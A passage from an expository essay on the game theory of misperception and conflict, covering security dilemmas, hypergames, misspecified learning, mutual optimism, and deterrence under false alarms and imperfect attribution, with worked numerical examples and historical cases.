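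Baliga and Sjöström match the three plans to historical cases. In 1912 Britain sought an understanding on warships with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year, but Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, with no intention of keeping it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. The cases show that leaders have used all three plans, but they don't test the model. In the model, the two sides exchange messages only once, and a side that sends a hawkish message can have peace only if the other side sends one too.

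Acharya and Ramsay allow talk in their own game and find that it does not help. If only one country can speak, and it has a limited number of messages to choose from, neither country ever shows restraint. Suppose there were a lowest reading at which the speaker would show restraint. With a slightly lower reading, the speaker would plan to attack, but it would want its rival to hold back just as much, so it would send whichever message was most likely to achieve that. The listener could not tell the two cases apart and would have the same reason to be wary as before.

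Acharya and Ramsay attribute the difference between their result and Baliga and Sjöström's to how much types differ in what they want. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk can help because the cost of arming varies widely between countries, so some will accept more conflict in exchange for certainty and others will not. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, talk fails because two countries with neighbouring readings want almost exactly the same thing, so no message appeals to one but not the other. The close link between the two sides' information does not by itself explain the failure, since Baliga and Morris had earlier constructed an example with linked types in which talk helps.

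The contrast is also weaker than it appears, because Baliga and Sjöström let both sides speak. Acharya and Ramsay prove that two-way talk with two messages each fails, but only for cases where b is less than a seventh of w and an attacker prefers a peaceful victim to one that fights back (g > 0). In the running example b is half of w, so their proof doesn't settle whether two-way talk could restore peace. The proof would apply if g rose to 0.9.

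They also claim that talk can help in some games where g is negative, such as the one with w = 8, W = 12 and b = 5. But the equilibrium they describe does not hold. It requires a country that is sure it faces a prisoner's dilemma to admit that it will attack. That country would do better to send the peaceful message and then attack a rival that believed it. They suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails, but they do not model such signals.

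### How far leaders reason

Few leaders would follow a chain of beliefs through 300 layers, and the result depends heavily on how many layers they follow. In the running example, a country that stops at n = 5 plays D at any reading of at least ξ. If the errors are small, those readings cover nearly all of the stag hunt. So peace could last if leaders reason through only a few layers, even where perfect reasoning would end it.

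Acharya and Ramsay reply that the hierarchy of beliefs is a metaphor for leaders' deep fears and suspicions about how far they can trust their rivals and how those rivals see them. This reading makes the model more believable but weakens what it proves. The theorem is striking because tiny errors are enough to rule out peace between countries that are sure of each other's motives. If leaders instead begin with a deep suspicion that the other side will attack, the simultaneous game already explains why they fight.

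Morris and Shin offer a different defence, that players can reach the right answer without working through the layers. In a two-player game, each player only has to assume that the other is equally likely to choose either action, and then pick the better response. In the investment example this rule leads to exactly the same choices as full reasoning, and in the running example it leads to H. Morris and Shin present the rule as a shortcut for economists and accept that it does not fully capture the players' reasoning. It also does not explain why a government with strong evidence of its rival's restraint would give that restraint only a 50% chance.

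The spread of fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model requires less reasoning from leaders. If 5% of countries were committed to arming, a government that followed the argument for two steps would expect about a third of its rivals to arm, and after two more steps it would expect all of them to. Governments might not even need to think ahead. If they reacted to the share of countries they had seen arm, the same steps could happen one after another, as an ordinary arms race.

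## Beliefs that are distorted at random

Every player so far has drawn the right conclusions from what it saw. A false alarm in Kydd's model can lead a peaceful state to arm, but its suspicion of 0.5 is sound, because half of the rivals that produce alarming reports are bad. Averaged over all reports, alarming and reassuring, the state's suspicion is 0.1, the true frequency of bad rivals. A Bayesian who allows for error in this way will often misjudge a particular rival, but its beliefs are correct on average.

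A distorted belief has no such link to the facts. Suppose a government has a suspicion of 0.5 because its chief adviser is a pessimist, not because of anything the rival did. Only one in ten of the rivals it views this way is bad, so if it arms against all of them, it is wrong nine times in ten.

### Players who see different games

The earlier models rule out such errors through the common-prior assumption. Before receiving private information, all players assign the same probabilities to every possible event, so they can later disagree only because they have seen different things. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, consider this a logical starting point if differences in belief come from sources like confidential intelligence and the advice each leader receives. The assumption does not allow for two governments reading the same dispatches and reaching different conclusions.

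Hypergames, which Peter Bennett introduced in 1977, are one way to do without a common prior. Each player has its own version of the game, which may have the wrong payoffs or omit available actions or even another player. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) describes several levels. In a first-level hypergame, neither side knows that the versions differ, so each solves its own and assumes that the other is solving the same one. In a second-level hypergame, at least one side knows that they differ, works out what the other will do in its mistaken version, and chooses the best reply. An attacker who feeds false readings to the operator of an industrial plant, as the Stuxnet computer worm did, is playing at the second level.

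Such errors can last because, if each player does what the other expected, neither has reason to question its view of the game, however wrong it is. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, distinguish strategic stability, where no player wants to change its action, from cognitive stability, where no player doubts its view of the game.

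In the running example, suppose two normal states have suspicions of 0.05 and 0.25, and each assumes that the other shares its figure. Both figures are below the cutoff of 1/3, so each state expects restraint from a normal rival and shows restraint itself, and they never discover that they disagree. If both suspicions are instead 0.5, each state expects H, plays H and sees H, and this outcome is just as stable.

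When one state has a suspicion of 0.1 and the other 0.5, the trusting state plays D and the suspicious one plays H. In the game as the trusting state sees it, no normal rival would play H, so it becomes certain that the other state is bad. The suspicious state expected H but sees D, which only a normal type plays, so it becomes certain that its rival is peaceful. After one encounter their attitudes have reversed, and the trusting state, which began with the accurate belief, is now hostile.

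Theorists can rewrite at least some hypergames as Bayesian games with more elaborate types, but Bakker and colleagues report reasons not to. A player who is unaware of something is hard to represent as one who assigns it a probability, and stability under misperception has no counterpart in the Bayesian version.

### When a wrong belief changes nothing

A mistaken belief does no harm if the player would have done the same thing without it. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein 1990) builds a general argument on this point, expanding the 1982 article *When Misperception Matters*. Stein uses "misperception" to mean a wrong assessment of the other side's preferences. This is closer to a distorted form of what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust than to their misperception of actions.

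Some players have a dominant strategy, a course of action that is best whatever the other side does. Such a player can be wrong about its rival, but knowing the truth would not have changed what it did. Stein's example is the US-Japanese crisis of 1940–41. Following the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, he treats it as a game of "deadlock", in which each side most wanted the other to give way but preferred war to a compromise. If Washington expected Tokyo to back down, correcting that mistake would not have prevented the war. He says much the same of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The strength of the American reaction surprised Moscow but had probably played no part in its decision to invade.

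The argument depends on the preferences it assumes. If either government in 1941 would have accepted a compromise once it was sure the other would fight, the game was not deadlock, and the mistake may have mattered a great deal.

A wrong belief can change a choice only when the choice depends on what the other side will do. Stein describes two kinds of player whose choices depend on this. A reciprocator, like the normal type in the running example, cooperates if it expects cooperation and stands firm if it expects firmness. An opportunist stands firm if it expects its rival to yield and yields if it expects its rival to stand firm. The effect of an error therefore depends on who makes it and whom it is about.

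| Player who is mistaken | What it wrongly believes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | Another reciprocator is bent on standing firm | A war that both could have avoided |
| Reciprocator | Another reciprocator is certain to cooperate | Cooperation |
| Opportunist | A reciprocator is certain to give way | A war that both could have avoided |
| Opportunist | Another opportunist is bent on standing firm | The mistaken player backs down |

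Stein suggests that Germany in July 1914 may fit the third row, if it believed Britain would stay out. He also draws two examples from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The crisis began because the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, wrongly expecting the United States to accept them. A second error may have helped to end it, if the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles because it wrongly thought the United States was ready to go to war.

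He also counts Neville Chamberlain's belief in Hitler's assurances at Munich among the errors that avoided a conflict. War followed within a year, so whether an error was good for peace can depend on how long a period one considers.

Stein examines the nine games that Snyder and Diesing found in their historical crises, and concludes that a wrong belief about preferences rarely changes the outcome and never causes a war on its own. But the nine do not include the stag hunt, and none of them has two reciprocators, which is the case where, by Stein's analysis, a false fear of aggression produces a needless war. Stein's conclusion should therefore do little to reassure anyone who thinks a real crisis was a security dilemma.

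In the running example, Stein's rule means that the size of an error matters less than whether it takes a government's suspicion past 1/3. A government whose suspicion is 0.3, three times the true figure of 0.1, still shows restraint. A further error of 0.04 would lead it to arm.

### Noise in the running example

An extension of the running example, made up for illustration, shows what happens when such errors are random. Bad types make up 10% of rivals, but each normal party's suspicion is 0.1 plus an error drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of σ. The two sides' errors are independent of each other and of either side's type. Each party treats its own suspicion as accurate, and any suspicion below zero counts as zero.

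If neither party knows about the noise, each assumes, as in a first-level hypergame, that the other shares its figure, and shows restraint whenever that figure is at most 1/3. Each does so with probability Φ((0.333 − 0.1)/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. At σ = 0.10 this probability is 99.0%, so two normal parties both show restraint about 98% of the time. At σ = 0.15 it is 94.0%, and both show restraint about 88% of the time, so the damage is fairly modest even when the typical error is larger than the true suspicion.

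Now suppose that both parties know that the other's suspicion is noisy, and that each knows the other knows this, and so on. Let q be the chance that a normal party plays D. A party with suspicion m then expects restraint from its rival with probability (1 − m)q. With g = 0.5 and l = 1 this has to be at least 2/3, so the party plays D only if

m ≤ 1 − 0.667/q

The chance that a normal party's suspicion is this low must in turn equal q, which gives

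q = Φ((0.9 − 0.667/q)/σ)

We can solve this by starting from q = 1, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the new q until the value stops changing. At σ = 0.10 the successive values are 0.990, 0.988 and 0.988, so q settles at 0.988 and peace is almost fully preserved.

At σ = 0.15, the process stops only when every party arms. In the first step, the 6% of normal parties with suspicions above 1/3 arm, which leaves q at 0.94. Because a party might now meet one of them, it shows restraint only if its own suspicion is at most 0.29, and q falls to 0.90. That lowers the limit to 0.26 and q to 0.85, and the next two steps lower q to 0.79 and then 0.64. Once q is below 2/3, even a party that is certain its rival is normal expects too little restraint to risk showing restraint itself, so everyone arms. This is the only solution at this level of noise.

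| Spread of the errors (σ) | Both show restraint, noise unknown | Chance that one normal party shows restraint, noise known (q) | Both show restraint, noise known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98% | 0.99 | 98% |
| 0.12 | 95% | 0.95 | 91% |
| 0.15 | 88% | 0 | 0% |

The share of normal parties that show restraint drops abruptly from about 92% to zero as the spread passes about 0.125. Someone watching two rivals slowly get worse at judging each other would therefore see little warning before restraint collapsed.

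Even where peace survives, noise makes it easier to upset. With known noise of σ = 0.10, peace breaks down if parties come to expect restraint from fewer than about 83% of normal rivals, compared with 74% without noise.

The unravelling resembles the arms race in which fear spreads from a few committed armers, but here the first to arm are normal parties that have misjudged their rivals. At σ = 0.15, only 6% of normal parties misjudge badly enough to arm for that reason alone. The other 94% arm because of what they expect from the 6% and from each other. Stein's rule needs to be qualified because he mostly considers how a player's error affects its own choice, but an error that both sides anticipate can also change the choices of players who judged correctly.

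Knowledge of the noise causes this collapse only when it is shared, because each side must worry about how the other will respond to its worries. Suppose at σ = 0.15 one party knows about the noise and the other does not. The informed party allows for a 6% chance that a normal rival will arm by mistake and shows restraint 90% of the time, while the uninformed party still shows restraint 94% of the time. Two normal parties then keep the peace in 84% of encounters, compared with 88% when neither knows.

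It also requires each party to see the error in its rival's judgement but not in its own. A party that knew its own suspicion was 0.1 plus noise would disregard the noise and go back to 0.1. If both did so, and both knew it, the original peace would return. Two governments with this problem would gain more from learning how unreliable their own assessments are than from learning the same about the other side's.

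### When noise creates peace

The same noise can make peace more likely when the true suspicion is above the cutoff. Suppose 40% of rivals are bad. With accurate beliefs, nobody shows restraint. With unrecognised noise of σ = 0.10, about a quarter of normal parties underestimate the danger enough to play D, and two normal parties keep the peace about 6% of the time. At σ = 0.15, they keep it 11% of the time.

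Random distortion can bring peace, but it also leads to attacks between normal parties. When only one side underestimates the danger, the other attacks it, which happens in 38% of encounters between normal parties at σ = 0.10. Including encounters with bad types, a normal party's average payoff is about −0.12, which is worse than the 0 it would get if everyone armed. The peace also disappears if both sides know about the noise, because each then expects at most a third of normal rivals to show restraint.

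A shared error leads to better outcomes. If both parties believed the suspicion was 0.1 when it was really 0.4, every normal party would play D and get 0.2 on average. Everyone would be better off than if they all knew the truth, although any one of them who learned it would do better to attack.

### Errors that lean one way

Shared errors of this kind are a systematic bias. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) links different errors to different routes to war, including conflict spirals, pre-emptive strikes, and the failure to prepare for war or deter an adversary. Spirals and pre-emptive strikes fit a state that exaggerates its rival's hostility, while failures to prepare or deter fit a state that underestimates it. In the simultaneous game, only exaggeration breaks the peace between normal parties, but a party that underestimates the danger loses 1 each time it shows restraint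 and a bad type attacks it.

In the running example, a small bias has no effect by itself. If every normal party overstates the danger by 0.1, its suspicion is 0.2, still well below the threshold of 1/3. But combined with noise, the same bias can decide whether peace holds. When suspicions are spread around 0.2 with σ = 0.10 and neither side knows it, two normal parties keep the peace 83% of the time instead of 98%. When both know it, q falls in successive steps from 0.91 to 0.75 to 0.18, and then to zero. The bias reduces the most noise that peace can withstand from about 0.125 to 0.06.

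A bias towards trust has the opposite effect. If suspicions are centred on 0.05 instead of 0.1, peace survives known noise of σ = 0.15, and about 95% of normal parties show restraint. Slightly too much trust can therefore preserve a peace that would fail if leaders' suspicions were just as erratic but correct on average.

### Why experience may not correct the error

Random errors and biases should both fade as a government gains experience, but they may persist if the government interprets that experience through the wrong model. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, give the example of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Security researchers first mistook it for a version of existing ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its makers had designed it to destroy,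 and the mistaken diagnosis delayed an effective response.

Economists call a model misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities it allows. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) work out what a player with such a model ends up believing and doing. They distinguish the objective game, which describes what really happens, from each player's subjective model, the set of explanations the player considers. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, every player does what is best given its belief, and that belief is confined to the explanations in its model that come closest to the truth.

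To measure closeness, write s(x) for how often the player takes action x, Q(y|x) for the true chance of result y after that action, and Qθ(y|x) for the chance according to explanation θ. The player settles on the θ that minimises

K(θ) = Σₓ s(x) Σᵧ Q(y|x) ln[Q(y|x)/Qθ(y|x)]

The logarithm measures how badly the explanation predicts each result, and the formula averages this over everything the player sees. The weights s(x) give little weight to the results of actions the player rarely takes, so the player's own behaviour affects what it learns.

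One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students and then sees them perform again. The two performances are independent, so a student who did badly will usually do better next time, whatever the instructor says. Criticism therefore tends to be followed by improvement, and praise by decline. An instructor who does not allow for this concludes that criticism works and becomes too critical, and further experience confirms the belief. A government that makes threats after unusually hostile acts by its rival could similarly come to believe that threats work.

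A similar trap can arise in the security dilemma. Suppose that a state meets a long series of rivals that see its move before they reply. One in ten is bad and always replies with H, and the other nine copy the state's move. The state, however, believes that rivals are hostile at some fixed rate that does not depend on its own moves. The best-fitting rate is then the overall share of hostile replies. If the state always plays D, it sees 10% hostile replies, which is below the cutoff, so it continues to play D. If it always plays H, it sees only hostile replies and continues to play H. Both are Berk-Nash equilibria, but the state's payoff is 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

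Occasional restraint would not free the state from the second. If it tried restraint once in every ten encounters, 91% of replies would be hostile, and it would conclude that most rivals are dangerous. It would have to show restraint in about three-quarters of encounters before the share of hostile replies fell below 1/3. A state that allowed for the effect of its own conduct would need only a few trials to notice that nine rivals in ten respond well to restraint. The state's belief that it does not affect its rivals' behaviour sustains the self-fulfilling prophecy that Jervis described.

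Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players who learn in this way settle into a pattern of behaviour, that pattern is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They do not claim that players always settle. If the players' models include the truth and the players observe enough to identify it, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### War by mutual optimism

Distorted beliefs about strength may matter as much as distorted beliefs about motives. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to do well in a war, there may be no settlement that satisfies both. Political scientists call these expectations mutual optimism, and they disagree about whether it can lead to war between rational states with a common prior.

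Fey and Ramsay argue that it cannot, and start with the example of a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one. The bet takes place only if both agree, and both then pay a small fee. If Bob bets only on a 4 or more, Alice should refuse to bet on a 4 because she can at best tie, even though a 4 seems to give her the better chance. The same goes for Bob, so neither bets on less than a 5. A 5 can then at best tie as well, which leaves only sixes. A bet between two sixes is a certain tie that costs both of them money, so neither ever bets, even with a 6.

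Their theorem applies the same reasoning to war. Suppose that two states share a prior, that war requires both to choose it, and that both know when it is about to happen. On average across the situations in which they fight, each state must expect its chance of victory to be worth at least its share of a settlement plus its costs of fighting. The two chances of victory add up to 1, and so do the two shares of the settlement. Adding the two conditions would therefore require 1 to be at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible. Fey and Ramsay extend the result to leaders who ignore bad news or take information at face value.

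In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object to the requirement that both sides choose war. The requirement lets either state impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight, and they argue that this produces the result, whatever the states believe. In their own model, one state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak, and the opponent accepts it or goes to war.

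Suppose that a strong opponent would win with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, that each side's cost of war is 0.1, and that the object in dispute is worth 1. A strong opponent accepts nothing less than 0.6, and a weak one accepts 0.3. If the two types are equally likely, the generous offer leaves the first state with 0.4. The low offer leaves it with 0.7 if the opponent is weak and leads to a war worth 0.2 if the opponent is strong, an average of 0.45. It therefore makes the low offer and ends up at war half the time. In general it makes the low offer when the chance of a strong opponent is no higher than

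k = (0.7 − 0.4)/(0.7 − 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6

Slantchev and Tarar call the first state optimistic when this chance is at or below k. They call the second state optimistic when that state is strong. With these definitions, war occurs in their model exactly when both states are optimistic.

No state in this example has a distorted belief, and the first state is not especially confident. It puts its chance of victory at 0.45, and a strong opponent puts its own at 0.7, so the two estimates add up to more than 1, as Blainey's argument requires. But after the costs of war, the first state expects 0.35 from fighting and the strong opponent expects 0.6, so both would prefer some settlements to war. They fight because the first state gambles on a better deal. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay reply that where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither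 always necessary nor always sufficient for one.

The two pairs of authors disagree partly over the meaning of a word. Slantchev and Tarar show that private information about strength can lead rational states to war, and in their example war can start without both states agreeing to fight. Fey and Ramsay show that expecting to gain from war will not lead two rational states with a common prior to both choose it over an available settlement.

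Blainey's original explanation is much easier to give if beliefs are distorted. Suppose that each state is convinced it would win with probability 0.7 and attributes the other's confidence to delusion. If war costs each state 0.1, both demand at least 0.6, and no division of 1 can satisfy them. In the dice game, Alice could infer something about Bob's roll from his willingness to bet. Here neither state learns anything from its rival's willingness to fight, because each thinks the other has no useful information. Fey and Ramsay accept that serious enough errors in handling information would allow such wars.

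A lost war is poor evidence of misperception. Stein separates misperception, a wrong view of the present, from miscalculation, which may only be a reasonable but failed bet on the future. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that they would lose a long war against the United States. They attacked Pearl Harbor because they saw a reasonable chance that Washington would negotiate rather than fight one, and because the American oil embargo was weakening their position every day.

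## Whether misperception weakens deterrence

Japan's leaders expected to lose a long war, but this did not deter them from attacking in 1941. Normal players in the security dilemma do not need to be deterred, because they gain more from peace than from attacking a peaceful rival. Deterrence is for parties that would gain by attacking if nobody retaliated, and misperception affects them differently.

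### An attacker who has to fear retaliation

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model deterrence by changing one player's preferences. The defender has the same payoffs as a normal player in the security dilemma, but the attacker gets x > 1 from an unanswered attack and loses z if it shows restraint and the defender strikes it anyway.

| | Defender plays D | Defender plays H |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker plays D** | Attacker 1, defender 1 | Attacker −z, defender g |
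| **Attacker plays H** | Attacker x, defender −l | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

The attacker moves first, as in the sequential security dilemma, and the defender then sees a signal of that move. If the attacker shows restraint, the signal wrongly indicates an attack with probability π. Both players know each other's payoffs, so there is no mistrust. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They developed it in the 1960s for arms control and later applied it to pollution and tax audits.

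If the defender never makes a mistake, deterrence works perfectly. An attack brings retaliation and a payoff of 0, while restraint brings 1.

If false alarms are possible, neither constant peace nor constant attack is an equilibrium. If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false and the defender would ignore it, so the attacker could attack unopposed and get x. If the attacker always attacked, every alarm would be genuine and the defender would always respond, so the attacker would do better to stop. In the only equilibrium, the attacker attacks with probability p and the defender responds to an alarm with probability r.

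The defender is willing to answer some alarms and ignore others only if its suspicion after an alarm is exactly at the coordination-game cutoff, which is 1/3 when g = 0.5 and l = 1. Setting p / (p + (1 − p)π) equal to 1/3 gives

p = π / (2 + π)

The attacker is willing to vary its behaviour only if both actions pay the same. Restraint pays 1 − πr(1 + z), because a false alarm sometimes brings undeserved retaliation. An attack pays (1 − r)x. Setting the two equal gives

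r = (x − 1) / (x − π(1 + z))

The table uses x = 1.5 and z = 1.

| Error rate (π) | Attacks | Alarms that the defender answers | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.4% | 36% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 9.1% | 45% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 16.7% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.67 |

More false alarms lead to more attacks and more retaliation. When false alarms are common, each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, so attacks must become more frequent before the defender will retaliate. Restraint also protects the attacker less from retaliation, so the defender must retaliate after more alarms to keep attacking from becoming the better choice. If the error rate exceeds 50%, undeserved retaliation makes restraint so unattractive that the attacker always attacks.

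Misperception steadily harms deterrence in this game. In the sequential security dilemma, very unreliable signals could restore peace because the second mover stopped acting on them, but here a defender who ignores alarms invites attack. Whatever the error rate, the defender believes after an alarm that the probability of an attack is 1/3, so two out of three retaliations hit a potential attacker who did nothing.

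Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. If the attacker gained 2 instead of 1.5 from an unanswered attack, the attack rate at π = 0.05 would stay at 2.4%, but the defender would answer 53% of alarms instead of 36%. If retaliation lowered the attacker's payoff by 1 more, whether or not it had attacked, the attack rate would again stay the same, but the defender would answer only 21% of alarms. The attack rate falls if an unanswered attack becomes worse for the defender. Doubling l to 2 halves the rate to 1.2%, because the defender will then act on weaker evidence.

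The political scientist George Tsebelis used this logic in 1989 to challenge the idea that higher fines reduce crime. If the police make an effort only when crime reaches a certain level, higher fines lead to less policing and leave the crime rate where it was. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that this extreme result requires the police to respond to the slightest change in the crime rate. With a more gradual response, higher fines reduce both crime and policing.

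If the defender could bind itself in advance, it would do better. At an error rate of 5%, it could stop all attacks and raise its payoff from 0.95 to 0.99 by committing to answer slightly more than 36% of alarms. But every alarm would then be false, so the defender would be tempted to break its commitment each time one sounded.

### When better evidence invites attack

Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but a more detailed signal can weaken it. Suppose the error rate is 5%, and a new sensor labels each alarm "certain" or "probable". One attack in five produces a "certain" alarm. The other four, and all false alarms, produce a "probable" one. The defender has lost no information, since it could ignore the labels and behave as before.

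However, at the old attack rate of 2.4%, only 29% of probable alarms are genuine, which is below the cutoff, so the defender would stop answering them. The attacker would then escape punishment four times in five and expect a payoff of 1.2 from attacking, compared with 1 from restraint. The attack rate therefore rises to about 3.0%, at which point probable alarms are worth answering again. The defender's payoff falls slightly, from 0.951 to 0.945.

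The harm disappears once the new sensor provides certain proof of more than a third of attacks. Attacks then stop, because the attacker expects a payoff of less than 1 from attacking even if the defender ignores every probable alarm. Attacks are most frequent, at about 3.6%, when the share is just below a third. A government that improves its evidence in stages could therefore see deterrence get worse before it gets much better.

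The new sensor makes the defender worse off only because the defender cannot commit itself to treating both kinds of alarm as it did before.

### Attacks of uncertain origin

A defender may know that someone has attacked without knowing who. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) extends the inspection game to several possible attackers, with cyberattacks as the main application. The defender can see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker.

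Defenders have mistaken a test for an attack, missed a real attack and blamed the wrong attacker. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but it was a simulation by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired. When the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into Defense Department networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The department first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from.

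In the model, each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from an attack, and the defender privately knows how much it wants to retaliate. Unlike in the basic game, nobody has to choose at random. An attacker strikes if its gain is above a threshold, and the defender retaliates against a suspect if its reason to do so is strong enough.

The attackers affect each other only through the defender's suspicions. Suppose an intrusion leaves traces that fit two states, A and B, equally well. If both attack equally often, the defender puts the chance that B is guilty at 50%, which is above the 1/3 cutoff for retaliation. If A starts to attack three times as often as B, that chance falls to 25%, and the defender leaves B alone. B can then attack more often too, because the defender is more likely to suspect A.

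This link does not lead to an endless rise in attacks. B's protection depends on how often it attacks compared with A, so B loses that protection if it comes to attack as often as A does. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium. In models of crime waves, by contrast, widespread crime overwhelms the police, so the same conditions can support either a high or a low crime rate.

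Some attackers try to get another state blamed for their attacks. According to American authorities, the Russian military agency GRU used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. The model predicts that attackers will imitate states that are already aggressive, as North Korea was when it hacked Sony Pictures, and states whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The case shows that attackers exploit suspicion of others, but it doesn't show whether Russia would have held back if it couldn't have made the attack look North Korean.

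Some improvements in attribution always help the defender, including fewer false alarms and better detection that doesn't change how hard it is to identify attackers. Missing an attack is also better than blaming the wrong state. If state A attacks, both errors let it escape blame and make it bolder, but blaming state B for A's attacks also makes evidence against B less convincing. The defender then hesitates even when B is guilty, so B becomes bolder as well.

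Detecting more attacks can leave a defender less able to retaliate if the attacks' origin is unclear. Suppose that of every six alarms that point to state B, four are attacks by B and two are false. The defender is 67% sure that B is guilty, and retaliates. New sensors then detect seven more attacks that look like B's but come from several other states, none responsible for more than three. Now B is responsible for only four of every 13 alarms (31%), and no other state for more than 23%. At these attack rates, the defender no longer has enough evidence to punish anyone.

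The 2018 US National Defense Strategy proposed concentrating on Russia and China. Baliga and colleagues argue that this encourages other attackers, whose activity gives Russia and China more cover. Wolitzky told MIT News that imperfect attribution "makes deterrence multilateral". A defender that can commit to a policy in advance does best by getting tougher with the adversaries it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. These are states whose attacks are easy to trace, or who would respond strongly to a higher risk of punishment. The defender may also do best to retaliate less after attacks of very unclear origin.

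In the model, a defender always benefits from a new means of retaliation that is more destructive than any it already has, but a milder one can weaken deterrence. This is probably because attackers would expect the defender to sometimes use the milder weapon instead of a harsher one. The result does not account for the risk that the target of retaliation might hit back.

### Tripwires and gradual claims

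A state can also take what it wants a little at a time, which Schelling called "salami tactics". In the South China Sea, for instance, China gradually builds installations on contested islands, and the United States has to judge whether they are civilian or military and whether to respond.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) models deterrence under misperception as a dispute over something worth 1. A claimant takes some amount, and a responder sees a noisy signal of how much. The responder can accept the claim and keep what is left, or start a conflict that leaves both with 0. The claimant can also take more than 1, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than fighting.

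If the responder saw the claim exactly, the claimant would take 1 and the responder would accept. With a noisy signal, the responder cannot always accept, because the claimant would then take as much as possible. Wolitzky shows that the claimant still takes 1 in any equilibrium with some chance of acceptance. In the most peaceful of these equilibria, the responder fights whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. There is always another equilibrium in which the responder fights whatever signal it sees.

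The risk of conflict depends on how noisy the signal is. With normally distributed errors, the chance of conflict is 62% when the standard deviation is 1, which is as large as the prize, and 30% when it is 0.5. (Wolitzky gives the 30% figure for a variance of 0.5, but his equations give it for a standard deviation of 0.5.) Even with a standard deviation of 0.1, the risk is about 4.5%.

Both sides would be better off if the claimant took 0.99 and the responder could see this. Because the responder cannot see it, a slightly smaller claim reduces the risk of conflict too little to be worth making. Announcing a modest claim does not help either, since a greedy claimant would say the same thing. Real adversaries could sometimes offer proof, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that revealing one's weapons makes one more vulnerable if war comes. They cite Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is a key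 reason arms control failed to prevent the Iraq War.

When the same dispute recurs, the responder may be able to limit the claimant to smaller gains. Schelling suggested using a tripwire, a line that everyone knows will trigger a response if crossed. He joked that America had to defend California, whatever Easterners thought of it, because otherwise the Soviets would conclude that they could also have Oregon and eventually the suburbs of Washington.

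Suppose the two sides settle on a claim of 0.8. The responder accepts if the signal is below a cutoff and fights if it is above. When the signal is above the cutoff, the responder still believes that the claimant has taken only 0.8 and that the bad signal is an accident, so it would get 0.2 now by accepting and nothing by fighting. It fights anyway because if it backed down, both sides would see this, deterrence would collapse, and they would move to the equilibrium in which every claim leads to conflict. The claimant keeps to 0.8 because a larger claim would make both immediate and lasting conflict more likely.

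Wolitzky proves that such a tripwire can support almost any division of the prize with very little conflict if the players are patient, both sides see the signal, and extreme signals are very strong evidence of an excessive claim.

If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant cannot tell when the responder has let a violation pass. The responder would then accept 0.2 after any signal, and the claimant would have no reason to stop at 0.8. Wolitzky shows that the responder cannot get anything under a large class of strategies. This class includes all strategies in which the claimant reacts only to past responses, and the responder reacts only to past responses and its latest signal. He does not rule out that the responder could do better under more complicated strategies.

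Acemoglu and Wolitzky write that private misperceptions "inevitably" lead to conflict. Wolitzky's own result is milder, since patient players with private signals can make conflict in any given round as rare as they like, although the claimant still takes everything. But if a conflict can never end once it has started, even a small risk in each round makes it almost certain eventually. The public version has the same problem, so a tripwire that works well for years may still eventually fail.

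### Threats that a rational state would carry out

In these games, the defender prefers to respond when it is sure an attack has happened. The harder question in the Cold War was whether anyone would start a nuclear war to keep a promise. Schelling wrote that no one doubted that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France.

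Strategists often represented this problem with the game of Chicken, in which mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides. Zagare objects in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of Chicken, because each side would rather exploit a restrained rival. Those who used Chicken to explain the Cold War peace therefore had to assume that leaders were rational when threats deterred them but irrational when they themselves threatened mutual destruction.

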